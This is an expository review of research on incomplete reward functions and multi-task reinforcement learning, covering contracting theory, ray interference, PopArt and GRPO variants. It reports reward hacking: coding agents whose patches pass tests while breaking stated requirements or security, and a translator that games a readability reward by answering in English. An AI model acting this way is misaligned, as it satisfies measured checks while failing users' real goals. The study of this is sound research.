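In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare a reward function to an employment contract. An ideal contract would fix the payment for every action in every circumstance. Real contracts have gaps because nobody can foresee everything, drafting takes time, and courts cannot verify some terms. Reward functions have gaps for similar reasons. Designers overlook side effects or run out of engineering time, and nobody knows how to build a training signal for some qualities. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard such gaps as routine and largely unavoidable.

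The multitask model applies directly to designing rewards for AI systems. Fetching coffee is really two tasks, getting the coffee and not hurting anyone on the way, though a designer may think of it as one. Similarly, engineers can reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but they have no easy way to reward the courtesy that keeps traffic flowing. If courtesy and speed compete, it may be better to reward speed less strongly than the engineers could.

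Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also describe a limit to the comparison. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes across a room will knock over a vase in its path. A human mover whose contract mentions only boxes will walk around the vase, because law, reputation and conscience add unwritten terms to the contract. They conjecture that AI systems will need a similar way to consult norms outside their reward.

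In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse how far a goal can fall when the reward omits it. They describe the world by a list of attributes that people want more of. The attributes draw on shared resources, so having more of one leaves less room for the others, and each has a minimum value. The reward increases with the attributes it covers and ignores the rest. If optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there, because otherwise lowering it slightly would free resources to raise a rewarded attribute and increase the reward.

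Their example is a system that recommends content. People care about the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Resources are limited, so the squares of the attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement quality and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. The designer rewards only revenue and engagement quality. As the system shifts resources toward them, it may pass through 5 units of each attribute, which gives the highest possible total, 20. The reward is only 10 at that point, so the system keeps going until the two rewarded attributes reach 7.07 each and the other two reach zero. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start. Because the total rises at first, someone who checked people's welfare early on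 would have concluded that the reward was working.

Driving an omitted attribute to its floor doesn't always reduce utility. If two attributes share 10 units and people value them equally at every level, 110 units of one and −100 of the other are still worth 10 in total. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives a condition under which the loss can become arbitrarily large. For every level of utility, the feasible states that reach at least that level must form a closed and bounded set, so that unlimited gains on one attribute can't make up for unlimited losses on another. Diminishing returns can satisfy this condition. Then optimizing any incomplete reward eventually pushes utility below any given level, if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough.

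These theorems describe an optimiser that maximises the reward fully, but real training usually stops earlier. They also assume that two goals never help each other. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can still gain, in theory, if they revise the reward at regular intervals as resources shift.

### An agent that cares a little

In these theorems, the agent gives the omitted goals no weight. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, allow it to give them some. *Reward hacking* means scoring well without doing what the designer wanted. They replace the worker's personal cost with a fixed budget of effort and assume that each quality of the output has diminishing returns. A number λ between 0 and 1 sets how far the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. If a quality has a true weight of *w* and a weight of *r* in the evaluation, the agent acts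 as if its weight were λr + (1 − λ)w. If the evaluation misses a quality, *r* is 0 and the weight falls to (1 − λ)w.

An agent has ten hours to divide between two qualities, each worth the square root of the hours spent on it. The best split is five hours on each, for a total value of about 4.47. But the evaluation covers only the first quality, with its true weight of 1.

| λ | Hours on measured quality | Hours on unmeasured quality | True value |
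|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 0.9 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 3.46 |

There is no longer a corner solution, because returns diminish and the agent still cares about the unmeasured quality. The neglect is mild at λ = 0.5 and severe at 0.9. Wang and Huang prove that an unmeasured quality never gets more effort than it would in the best allocation, and that it gets less whenever the agent's allocation and the best one both give it some.

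The proof is sound, but its assumptions about weights already contain much of the conclusion. Wang and Huang's claim that the result holds for any evaluation with fewer outputs than qualities is too broad, because an agent that maximised a single output equal to the true value would divide its effort perfectly. The proof covers evaluations that leave some qualities out entirely, so the number of outputs matters less than whether each quality affects the score in the right proportion. Wang and Huang also accept that an unmeasured quality can benefit from effort on a measured one when the two go together.

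Their second result is about agents with many software tools. Each tool adds a quality to check, and each pair of tools may add another, since an agent can use both tools correctly and still pass the wrong output from one to the other. If every pair counts, 10 tools have 55 qualities and 50 tools have 1,275. A designer limited to five checks per tool can cover 50 of the 55 qualities but only 250 of the 1,275. Wang and Huang report no experiment, but they propose giving the same language model larger and larger sets of tools and measuring the qualities that its evaluation leaves out.

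### What stands in for fatigue

A language model doesn't get tired, so effort on one goal must compete with effort on another for some other reason. The closest equivalent to fatigue is a length penalty, which subtracts a small amount of reward for every token, whatever the token is for. Tokens that help a program pass its tests can add more reward than the penalty removes, but tokens that only make the program easier to read just reduce the reward. Under a step limit, extra steps have no downside until the limit is near, and then each step used for one goal leaves one fewer for the others. In training, goals compete for updates and the capacity of the network.

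An agent may neglect an unmeasured goal even when none of these limits matters. GRPO scores each attempt as a whole, so if only one of four attempts passes the tests and its code is messy, the update makes messy code more likely along with correct code. If tidy programs pass more often, the same rule makes the code tidier, even though the reward does not measure tidiness. Training on tests alone could therefore help or harm an unmeasured quality, depending on how that quality correlates with success.

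In training, the counterpart of a fixed wage is a zero-gradient prompt, from which the model learns nothing. The model keeps its habits from human text and earlier training, which play the same role as the teacher's willingness to work without extra pay. Leaving a measurable goal out of the reward is a good idea only if these habits already produce decent work on that goal.

The comparison fails because a contract changes what a worker earns, while training changes the agent itself. A teacher whose bonus ends can go back to teaching creative thinking the next day, but a network that has learned to write for the tests will keep doing so after training ends, when no reward is being computed. This also makes instructions more important than in the economic model. A language model can act on a request for tidy code even if no reward ever covered tidiness.

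### Neglect in working code

Programming is a good place to look for this kind of neglect, because running tests is easier than judging the rest of a program's quality. Several benchmarks now score both. They evaluate only finished models, so their results can show that agents neglect a quality but not that a reward caused the neglect. The model may have learned the same faults from human-written code, or the quality may be hard to achieve. To isolate the effect of the reward, an experimenter would have to train copies of one model on the same problems with the same amount of computation, vary only how much the neglected quality counts toward the reward, and then score that quality in every copy.

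He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Gate*, built 303 repair tasks in 75 open-source Python projects. They took requirements from reviewers' comments on real code and created bugs whose repair raised the same issue. In one task, a program must report an error when it meets an unsupported data type, and the message must name the type. One set of tests checks the repair and another checks the reviewer's requirement. The researchers also confirmed that a patch could pass the repair tests and fail the requirement tests, and that another could pass both.

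Four language models attempted every task, with up to 100 steps each. They received the requirement in plain words. Of the 644 patches that passed the functional tests, 221 (34%) broke the requirement. Even GPT-5.5, the strongest of the four, broke it in 67 of its 227 working patches.

He and colleagues then ran the same tasks without telling the agents about the requirement.

| Model | Repair works, requirement hidden | Repair works, requirement given | Passes both, hidden | Passes both, given |
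|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6% | 74.9% | 41.3% | 52.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 71.6% | 61.7% | 36.3% | 39.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.0% | 66.7% | 38.0% | 42.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.8% | 9.2% | 3.3% | 4.3% |

Across the four models, about half of the working patches met an unstated requirement. Some of this may be luck, but the result suggests that language models are better at meeting unstated requirements than the robot with the boxes. Stating the requirement raised the number of patches that passed both sets of tests from 360 to 423, but cut the number of working patches by about 60.

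That loss looks like displacement, where attention to one goal reduces success on the other. He and colleagues suggest a simpler possibility, that the extra requirement makes the repair more complex and leads agents away from an easy patch that would have worked. They ran each model only once per task in each condition and varied the instruction, not the reward. The experiment also can't distinguish agents that neglected a requirement from agents that tried and failed to meet it.

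### Security that is present but incomplete

Examining failed programs can help show whether a model neglected a goal or tried and failed to meet it. *DUALGAUGE* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pairs each of 307 programming tasks, written as plain descriptions, with functional tests and security tests. The security tests try specific attacks, such as a file name that leads outside the permitted folder. In Python, GPT-5 passed all the functional tests on 38.6% of tasks, all the security tests on 34.5%, and both sets on 14.8%. None of the ten language models that answered directly, rather than working as agents, passed both sets on as many as 15% of tasks in any of three programming languages.

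The low joint score looks like a trade-off, but the numbers don't show one. If passing one set of tests had no bearing on passing the other, GPT-5 would pass both on 38.6% × 34.5% of tasks, or 13.3%. The actual figure is slightly higher. If GPT-5 usually gave up security to make its programs work, the figure should be lower. (Easy tasks could hide a trade-off, since a model is likely to pass both sets on them.)

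Patir and colleagues also examined a sample of the failures by hand. In nine of the ten cases where a program mishandled hostile input, it contained a defence, such as a length limit or a list of forbidden patterns, that didn't cover the attack. The models had put some effort into security, but not enough. This is closer to Wang and Huang's agent, which gives an unmeasured quality too little effort, than to the teacher at the corner, who gives it none. The failures are also consistent with the models believing their defences were complete.

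The software around a model can misdirect effort too. On the study's Python tasks, the coding agent Codex passed both sets of tests 24.3% of the time, and another agent, OpenHands, 9.5%. Both ran on GPT-5.4, so a difference in how the model was rewarded can't explain the gap. OpenHands spent more than half of its actions on routines that suit an existing project, such as listing folders and searching for instruction files, although each task began in an empty folder.

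### Code that the next change has to build on

Maintainability is harder to test than security because the problems caused by neglecting it appear later. *Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2026) presents 21 small C++ projects in which a tempting shortcut would satisfy the functional tests but make the code harder to change. In one, the agent extends an addition function to more and more types of number, either by writing a single general definition or by pasting in a new copy for each type. Both work, but only the general definition passes the hidden check of the code's structure.

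Zhu and colleagues ran 23 combinations of language model and set-up on every project, for a total of 483 attempts. Of these, 239 passed the functional tests, but 64 of those (27%) failed the structural check. The agents received an ordinary feature request that didn't mention maintainability, so the result shows what they do when nobody asks for it. The projects were designed around shortcuts, so the 27% doesn't estimate how often agents take them in ordinary work. The structural checks also look for particular patterns in the code, so they are a narrow measure of good structure.

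*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) followed code over a longer period. For each of 36 problems, agents built a program from a specification, then repeatedly extended their own code as new requirements arrived, with 196 stages in total. The agents never saw the tests or knew which requirements would come next. One of the benchmark's measures is *erosion*, the share of a program's complexity that is in functions with more than ten independent paths through them. High erosion means that a few tangled functions contain most of the complexity.

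Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs. In one run, the main function of a program by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, as the agent added nearly identical blocks of code for each new option. Orlanski and colleagues found that erosion rose in 53% of 473 public Python projects over their history. Average erosion was 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in the public projects. Those projects differ from the benchmark's programs in age, size and purpose, so authorship may explain only part of the gap.

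The agents had no limit on steps or spending, and GPT-5.5 averaged six minutes per stage in runs that could last two hours, so a tight budget doesn't explain the decay. The standard prompt told the agents only to solve the problem and keep track of software dependencies. When Orlanski and colleagues added a list of bad habits to avoid, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, so the agent was able to write better-structured code than it did under the standard prompt.

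The improvement may have made the code less correct. The share of stages at which GPT-5.5 passed every test fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. GPT-5.3 Codex's code was also much less eroded with the same prompt, but its share stayed at 11.2%. The figures for the standard prompt come from each model's best run, which may exaggerate the losses. On average, the prompts Orlanski and colleagues tried made the agents' initial code cleaner but did little to slow its later decay.

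Erosion matters only if it makes later work harder, which has to be tested separately. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed the bodies of functions from existing projects and had agents rewrite them. They kept the rewrites that restored the original behaviour, then gave an agent the same follow-up task on the agent-written code and on the human original. Agents solved fewer follow-up tasks on the agent-written code in 12 of 16 pairings of a language model with a benchmark, more in three and the same number in one. In the pairing with the largest drop, they solved 45.2% of the tasks on the human code and 32.0% on the agent-written code.

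Two versions of a program can pass the same tests and still differ in how well they support the next change. Standard complexity measures mostly failed to predict when the agent-written version would cause trouble. Differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors were better predictors. Adding a complexity score to the reward might therefore produce simpler functions without making the code easier to build on.

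## Why does one task take over when several share a network?

A task can also fall behind when the reward measures it accurately and gives it the same weight as every other task. The weights apply to the tasks' scores, but the network learns from their *gradients*. A task's gradient points in the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises its score fastest, and the gradient's length is how fast the score rises in that direction. When several tasks share a network, the training algorithm adds their gradients and moves the parameters a small step along the sum. Equal weights don't make the gradients equally long.

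Suppose two tasks have gradients g₁ and g₂. After a small step along g₁ + g₂, the score on the second task changes in proportion to

$$\lVert g_2\rVert^2 + \rho\,\lVert g_1\rVert\,\lVert g_2\rVert$$

The bars denote length, and ρ is the cosine of the angle between the gradients. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. The first term is the second task's gain from its own gradient. The second term is the effect of the other task's gradient on it, which is harmful if ρ is negative. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues use this cosine to measure *interference* in *Ray Interference* (2019).

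The second task gets worse whenever its gradient is shorter than −ρ times the first task's, where ρ is the cosine between the two gradients. At a cosine of −0.5, this happens when its gradient is less than half as long as the first task's, and at −0.1, when it is less than a tenth as long. If the gradients are at right angles, a long gradient on one task doesn't directly hurt the other. So it matters both whether the tasks' gradients point in opposing directions and why some are longer than others.

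### Ray interference

Schaul and colleagues at DeepMind studied the smallest problem they could find in which one task suppresses another. An agent sees one of two contexts and picks one of two actions. In the first context, action 1 earns a reward of 1 and action 2 earns nothing, and in the second the rewards are swapped. This is a *contextual bandit*, a reinforcement learning problem in which each choice ends the episode.

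The policy has three parameters. Two of them each affect a single context, and the third, θ₃, makes action 1 more likely in both. If J₁ and J₂ are the probabilities of choosing correctly in the two contexts, then

$$J_1 = \sigma(\theta_1+\theta_3), \qquad J_2 = \sigma(\theta_2-\theta_3)$$

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) turns any number into a probability. Training maximises J₁ + J₂, so the contexts have equal weights, and the agent can get as close as it likes to a perfect score on both. Nothing about this objective requires a sacrifice.

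The gradients are

$$\nabla J_1 = J_1(1-J_1)\,(1,\,0,\,1), \qquad \nabla J_2 = J_2(1-J_2)\,(0,\,1,\,-1)$$

They conflict only in the last entry, because the first context needs a higher θ₃ and the second a lower one. That is enough to make the cosine −1/2 everywhere. Write c₁ for J₁(1 − J₁) and c₂ for J₂(1 − J₂). In the limit of very small steps, the two scores then change at the rates

$$\dot J_1 = 2c_1^2 - c_1c_2, \qquad \dot J_2 = 2c_2^2 - c_1c_2$$

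If an agent is right half the time in the first context and a tenth of the time in the second, c₁ is 0.25 and c₂ is 0.09. The first score changes at a rate of 2 × 0.0625 − 0.0225, or about +0.10, and the second at 2 × 0.0081 − 0.0225, or about −0.006. The agent gets better at the task it already does well and worse at the other, even though the other has much more room to improve.

The decline in J₂ is temporary. When we solve the equations numerically, J₂ falls to about 0.083 and begins to recover once J₁ has passed 0.8, because a nearly solved task has a small gradient. But J₂ takes nearly three times as long to reach 0.5 as it would if each context had its own network.

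Schaul and colleagues call a region *winner-take-all* if following the combined gradient improves one task while no other improves. When both scores, J₁ and J₂, are close to zero, the agent is in such a region whenever one score is less than half of the other. If the starting points are spread evenly over all directions from zero, about 59% of them meet this condition. An agent that begins badly at both tasks is therefore more likely than not to start by getting worse at one of them.

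The resulting delay can be far longer than in the worked example. Suppose the agent has reached 0.99 on one context and the other has dropped to 0.01. The total score then rises at a rate of about 0.0002, compared with 0.125 when both scores are 0.5. On a learning curve this looks like a *plateau*, a long stretch in which almost nothing happens before progress resumes. In simulations that started from a combined score of 0.2 out of 2, half of the runs hit a plateau flat enough to make learning about ten times slower than necessary. (The name comes from a plot of these learning paths, which looks a bit like a ray fish.)

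The problem gets worse with more tasks. With eight contexts and eight actions, the simulated agents typically learned a few contexts together and then the rest one at a time, with a plateau before each. Each plateau took exponentially longer to escape than the one before. Schaul and colleagues suggest that this happens because performance on the last contexts has been falling through every earlier stage, and because the network can then learn them only through changes that leave all the earlier ones intact.

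### Why supervised learning escapes

One task takes over partly because gradients conflict and partly because a reinforcement learning agent produces its own training data. An agent that rarely picks the right action in a task rarely gets a reward, so it learns slowly on the tasks it is worst at. In the equations, the factor J in J(1 − J) represents this effect by shrinking the gradient when performance is poor.

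In *supervised learning*, the algorithm shows the network the right answer every time, and the factor becomes 1 − J. The weakest task then has the longest gradient. The same point, J₁ = 0.5 and J₂ = 0.1, gives very different rates under the two methods. (The overall speeds of the methods aren't comparable, so only the contrast within each row matters.)

| Training method | Rate for J₁ | Rate for J₂ |
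|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, shared network | +0.103 | −0.006 |
| Reinforcement learning, separate networks | +0.125 | +0.016 |
| Supervised learning, shared network | +0.025 | +0.117 |

In the supervised case, the cosine is still −1/2, so the tasks still interfere, but the interference favours the task that is behind. At J₁ = 0.9 and J₂ = 0.1, supervised training lowers J₁ for a while as it raises J₂. Schaul and colleagues prove that this version has no plateaus. Separate networks remove the interference, because one task's gradient never changes another task's parameters, but a task with a low score still starts slowly.

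Random exploration also helps keep one task from taking over. If one action in ten is random, even a very poor policy sometimes finds the right answer, so its gradient doesn't vanish. By contrast, a curriculum that gives more practice to tasks showing recent progress strengthens the task that is already ahead.

GRPO softens the effect in this toy problem but doesn't remove it. It divides by the standard deviation, which boosts rare successes. In the same bandit with very large groups, this replaces J(1 − J) with its square root. The rates at the same point become +0.175 and +0.009, so the weaker task now improves slowly. With groups of eight attempts, 43% of the groups in the weaker context contain no success and provide no learning signal. The weaker task's average rate is then about −0.004, and the same point is again in a winner-take-all region. When success rates are close to zero, a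 group almost never has more than one success, and the figure of 59% applies again.

### Evidence from language models

Results from a bandit with three parameters, one of them designed to cause a conflict, can't establish that the same thing happens in a language model. Schaul and colleagues themselves stress that many deep reinforcement learning systems show no plateaus and that learning one task often helps with another.

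In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in a language model. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 256 mathematics problems so hard that it almost never solved them, even in many attempts. They then repeated the training with 256 easier problems mixed in, which the model already solved about 30% of the time. Progress on the hard problems was faster at first but soon stopped, and the model could eventually solve fewer of them than a model trained on the hard set alone. The result was even worse when the easier problems were ones the model already solved 60% of the time.

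Qu and colleagues also ran the experiment with just one easy problem and one hard one. When the model trained on the hard problem alone, it earned no reward until it happened to produce a correct answer, and then it improved quickly. When they added an unrelated easy problem, the model mastered that one but stayed stuck on the hard one. A closely related easy problem interfered less, but the model still needed many more training steps to learn the hard problem than when it trained on that problem alone.

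These learning curves look like ray interference, and Qu and colleagues interpret them that way, but the curves don't establish that the gradients opposed each other. A problem with no successes is a zero-gradient prompt, so training on it can't counter changes that make success even less likely. The model might stop making useful guesses on that problem simply because training strengthens the habits that solve the easy one. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports a similar pattern, called *negative interference*, in which learning some problems makes a model worse at others, and training concentrates on problems the model could already solve. When each model gets many attempts per problem, the trained model solves fewer problems than the original. Ramesh and colleagues likewise saw easy number puzzles dominate training while harder logic puzzles lagged, although uneven rates of zero-gradient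 prompts contributed to that.

*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (August 2026) presents contrary evidence. Zhu, Jin and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics, science, logic and code. They compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates written solutions, and tried each method with the four tasks mixed together and with one task after another.

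| Training | Maths | Science | Logic | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 83.1% | 34.9% | 31.0% | 15.0% |
| Supervised, mixed | 84.6% | 38.9% | 34.0% | 16.0% |
| Supervised, one after another | 78.2% | 31.1% | 9.0% | 14.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, mixed | 85.2% | 43.2% | 37.0% | 15.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, one after another | 86.6% | 49.3% | 43.0% | 17.3% |

Training on a single task with reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the other three by 2.3 percentage points on average, whereas supervised training lowered it by 5.1. To see why, Zhu, Jin and colleagues compared the total change that each task made to the parameters. Under reinforcement learning, the changes for different tasks had a cosine of around 0.00001, about what two random directions would give in a network that size. Under supervised training, the cosines had absolute values between 0.1 and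 1, and some were negative. The supervised changes were also more than two hundred times larger than those from reinforcement learning.

The supervised model in the table improved on all four tasks when its data were mixed, and collapsed only when it stopped seeing the earlier tasks. That collapse is *catastrophic forgetting*, a different problem from one task dominating a shared batch. It doesn't contradict Schaul and colleagues, who found that supervised learning prevented such dominance, because their supervised learner saw both contexts throughout.

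The near-zero cosines are harder to reconcile with ray interference, since they suggest that broad subjects such as logic and code barely affect each other during reinforcement learning. But this evidence is not conclusive. Zhu, Jin and colleagues compared the end results of separate training runs, and gradients that cancel out over a whole run may still conflict at particular steps. They also compared different subjects, whereas Qu and colleagues found interference between easy and hard problems within one subject. Other pairs of tasks may not be as independent, either. *ASTOR* (2026), which trains one model on several coding tasks, describes earlier specialist coding models as degrading sharply outside the task they were trained on.

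One result in the table still hints at competition. Mixed reinforcement learning achieved an average relative gain of 12.6%, about half the 24.9% from training on one task after another. If the tasks were independent, mixing them should barely reduce the gain, unless each task received less training when mixed. Zhu, Jin and colleagues mention unequal gradients as a possible cause but don't investigate it.

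### When one game pays more than another

Unequal gradients were a familiar problem in game-playing agents well before anyone trained language models this way. The main cause in those agents was that some games award more points than others.

In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) set out to train a single network on 57 Atari games. They started from IMPALA, an agent that multiplies each update by the difference between the *return* (the discounted sum of rewards that follow an action) and the return the network had predicted. If good moves beat the prediction by 10 points in one game and by 1 point in another, the first game's gradients are about ten times longer, other things being equal. By the rule for two gradients, the shared update then makes the second game worse whenever the cosine between the two gradients is below −0.1.

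The standard remedy had been to clip every reward to a range such as −1 to 1, but this changes the agent's objective. If all the rewards in a game are positive and large, a clipped agent maximises how often it scores rather than how much, so it will choose two small rewards over one huge one. Clipping also leaves the games with unequal returns. Suppose one game gives a clipped reward of 1 every 10 steps and another every 1,000 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the average return is 10 in the first and 0.1 in the second. The gap also changes during training. As an agent gets better at a game, it collects more reward, which makes that game's updates larger and produces the same rich-get-richer pattern as in the bandit, though from a different source.

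PopArt instead keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the returns for each game, and measures returns on that game's own scale. For game *i*, the policy update becomes

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \left(\frac{G-\mu_i}{\sigma_i} - n_i(s)\right)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

where G is the return and nᵢ(s) is the network's prediction on the same normalised scale. A return one standard deviation above the prediction now counts equally in every game.

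The running statistics keep changing, and each change would make the network's predictions wrong. PopArt therefore adjusts the final layer of the value network to cancel every change exactly. For example, if a game has a mean return of 100 and a standard deviation of 50, an output of 0.4 stands for a return of 100 + 0.4 × 50 = 120. If the mean then rises to 150 and the standard deviation to 100, PopArt adjusts the final layer so that the output becomes −0.3, which still stands for 120.

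Hessel and colleagues scored each game so that 0% is random play and 100% is human performance, then took the median over all 57 games.

| Agent | Clipped rewards | Original rewards |
|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 59.7% | 0.3% |
| IMPALA with PopArt | 110.7% | 107.0% |

With the original rewards, the ordinary agent played half of the games at or barely above chance level. Rescaling alone brought the same design to human level on the median game, which no single network had done before on the full set. The improvement with clipped rewards suggests that differences in how often games gave rewards had also been limiting the agent. Even with a median above 100% of human performance, the agent could be far below human level on almost half of the games. PopArt changes only the lengths of the updates, so games can still pull the network in opposing directions.

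For language models, this problem has largely disappeared. Many tasks give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and GRPO cancels differences in scale anyway. Four attempts with rewards of 1,000, 0, 0 and 0 have the same advantages as four with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, because the mean and standard deviation grow by the same factor. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so differences in scale remain. Scale can also matter when the same answer receives several different rewards, since an algorithm may add them together before it normalises.

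### Unequal gradients in language models

Equal advantages still don't produce gradients of equal length. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, used GRPO to train two Qwen models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and a Llama model with 3 billion. The first task mixture combined competition programming, mathematics problems, financial questions about tables, and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model uses arithmetic to reach a target number. The second combined three mathematics datasets, which were simple arithmetic, MATH, and the harder DeepScaleR. Every batch drew on the tasks with equal probability, so dataset size couldn't favour any of them.

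In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the squared length of the arithmetic gradient was up to 33 times that of the other mathematics tasks, so the gradient itself was up to 5.7 times as long. In the broader mixture, programming had the longest gradients throughout, with a squared length up to 15 times that of the mathematics problems.

One task can crowd out another even when the two don't conflict. If arithmetic's gradient has a length of 5.7, another task's has a length of 1, and the two are at right angles, their sum points almost entirely along the arithmetic gradient, with a cosine of 0.985. The other task still moves by its full amount, but the methods engineers use to control the step can slow it. A single learning rate applies to all tasks, and Wu and colleagues argue that it has to be low enough to keep the task with the longest gradient stable, which is too low for the others.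 Gradient clipping, a common safeguard, has a similar effect. If it limits the combined gradient to a length of 1, the other task gets only 17% of the step it would have taken alone.

Wu and colleagues found that the tasks with longer gradients were not reliably the ones with more to gain, so potential gain does not justify their greater length. They measured how much each task's training reward was rising at several points in the run. Programming had the longest gradients in its mixture but among the smallest gains, and arithmetic gained least of the three mathematics tasks in the second half of training. Longer gradients did tend to go with faster improvement within a single task, but this pattern did not hold between tasks, which the algorithm implicitly compares by gradient length.

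A second test sampled tasks with longer gradients more often. If gradient length were a good guide to potential, this should have raised average accuracy.

| Model | Four mixed tasks: equal sampling | Four mixed tasks: by gradient | Three maths tasks: equal sampling | Three maths tasks: by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 3 billion | 52.4% | 50.5% | 63.3% | 64.2% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 46.6% | 46.1% | 55.6% | 55.2% |
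| Qwen, 7 billion | 62.0% | 60.5% | 69.7% | 66.0% |

The average fell in five of the six comparisons. In the larger Qwen model, arithmetic rose from 99.2% to 99.6% while DeepScaleR dropped from 41.4% to 34.2%. This closely fits the definition of crowding out, since training moved toward a task with almost nothing left to gain and away from one with much more room to improve. But Wu and colleagues caused that shift deliberately through sampling. They didn't test whether equalising the gradients in an ordinary run would improve the neglected tasks, so it's still unclear how much harm the natural imbalance does.

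Nobody has a good explanation for the imbalance. Wu and colleagues checked whether the size of the advantages explained it, but found that the same advantage went with very different gradient lengths in different tasks. Accuracy had no consistent relationship with gradient length across tasks, and neither did prompt length. The financial questions had the longest prompts and large gradients, but arithmetic had the largest gradients in its mixture and the shortest prompts. A policy-gradient update is an advantage multiplied by the gradient of the answer's log-probability, so the difference presumably comes from that gradient, or from how much the gradients of different answers reinforce or cancel each other. Some of the measured gradient length could also be noise, which makes a gradient longer without making it more useful.

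The imbalance itself is well documented in language models, but the evidence for ray interference comes only from learning curves, and the dominance of large rewards has been seen mostly in older game-playing agents. These language models all have at most 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and larger networks may have more room to keep tasks separate.

Developers of leading models now often avoid joint training at the stage where these problems arise. Lambert (2026), in the lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, describes a recipe that uses reinforcement learning to train a separate specialist for each domain, then trains one final model to imitate them all. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash introduced the recipe, and DeepSeek V4 and recent GPT models also use it. Schaul and colleagues had listed the same idea as a remedy in 2019. The domains share a network again in the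 last stage, where the final model writes its own answers and the specialists guide it token by token. The specialists still provide guidance when an answer is wrong, so a domain in which the model starts out badly can still produce a strong gradient. This doesn't necessarily make the gradients from different specialists more equal in length.

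## Why does the easiest reward win when a language model is trained on several?

Training a separate specialist for each domain doesn't help when the competing goals apply to the same answer. A solution to a mathematics problem may have to be correct, short and in a format that software can read, and designers often reward each quality separately. They usually add up the rewards for each attempt and apply GRPO to the totals. The model then tends to master the easiest quality first, sometimes at the expense of the one that matters most.

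### The reward that varies most

GRPO learns only from differences between attempts at the same prompt, so a reward affects the update only to the extent that it varies across those attempts. Suppose two independent rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. Their sum has a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.1²), or about 1.005, so the first reward has a correlation of 0.995 with the sum and the second 0.10. Normalising the sum doesn't change these correlations, so the advantage depends almost entirely on the first reward.

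Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove a general version for very large groups:

$$\operatorname{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \sum_{j\neq i}\operatorname{Cov}(R_i,R_j)}{\sigma\,\sigma_i}$$

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of reward *i* and σ is the standard deviation of the total. For independent rewards, the covariances are zero and the correlation is σᵢ/σ.

How much a reward varies depends on its units and on how hard it is to earn. A reward of 0 or 1 that the model earns with probability *p* has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), which is largest when *p* is one half. Suppose the model gets the format right half the time and the answer right 1% of the time. If the two rewards are independent and equally weighted, the format reward has a correlation of 0.98 with the total reward, and the correctness reward has a correlation of 0.20. The imbalance shrinks once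 the model has mastered the format, but by then training may have damaged the harder skill.

Ichihara and colleagues trained three small language models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Under GRPO, the readability score of Llama-3.2-3B rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model avoided difficult Japanese words by answering in English. GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's output to the original model's only 35.6% of the time. When the researchers trained the same model to translate into Chinese, the share of outputs in a language other than Chinese rose from 14.7% to 68.7%.

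MO-GRPO divides each reward by its own standard deviation before adding them. The two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1 then both have a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage. With this change, Llama's Japanese translations scored 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for accuracy, and the judge preferred them 68.8% of the time. When translating into Chinese, Llama wrote in another language only 5.6% of the time.

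Much of the damage came from a readability score that ignored the language of the answer. When Ichihara and colleagues added a heavy penalty for answers that weren't in Chinese, the share of GRPO's answers in other languages dropped to 1.2%, and its win rate was 71.5%, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0%. Using a fixed scale for each reward, estimated in advance from older data, also prevented the problem. The rewards needed comparable scales, but the algorithm didn't have to recompute them for every group.

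### Different results, same advantage

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) showed that adding the rewards first also loses information. Suppose the model makes two attempts at a prompt, and each attempt is scored 0 or 1 on two rewards. If the totals are 0 and 1, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. Totals of 0 and 2, or 1 and 2, give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap. An attempt that scores 1 on both rewards therefore gets no more credit than one that scores 1 on a single reward.

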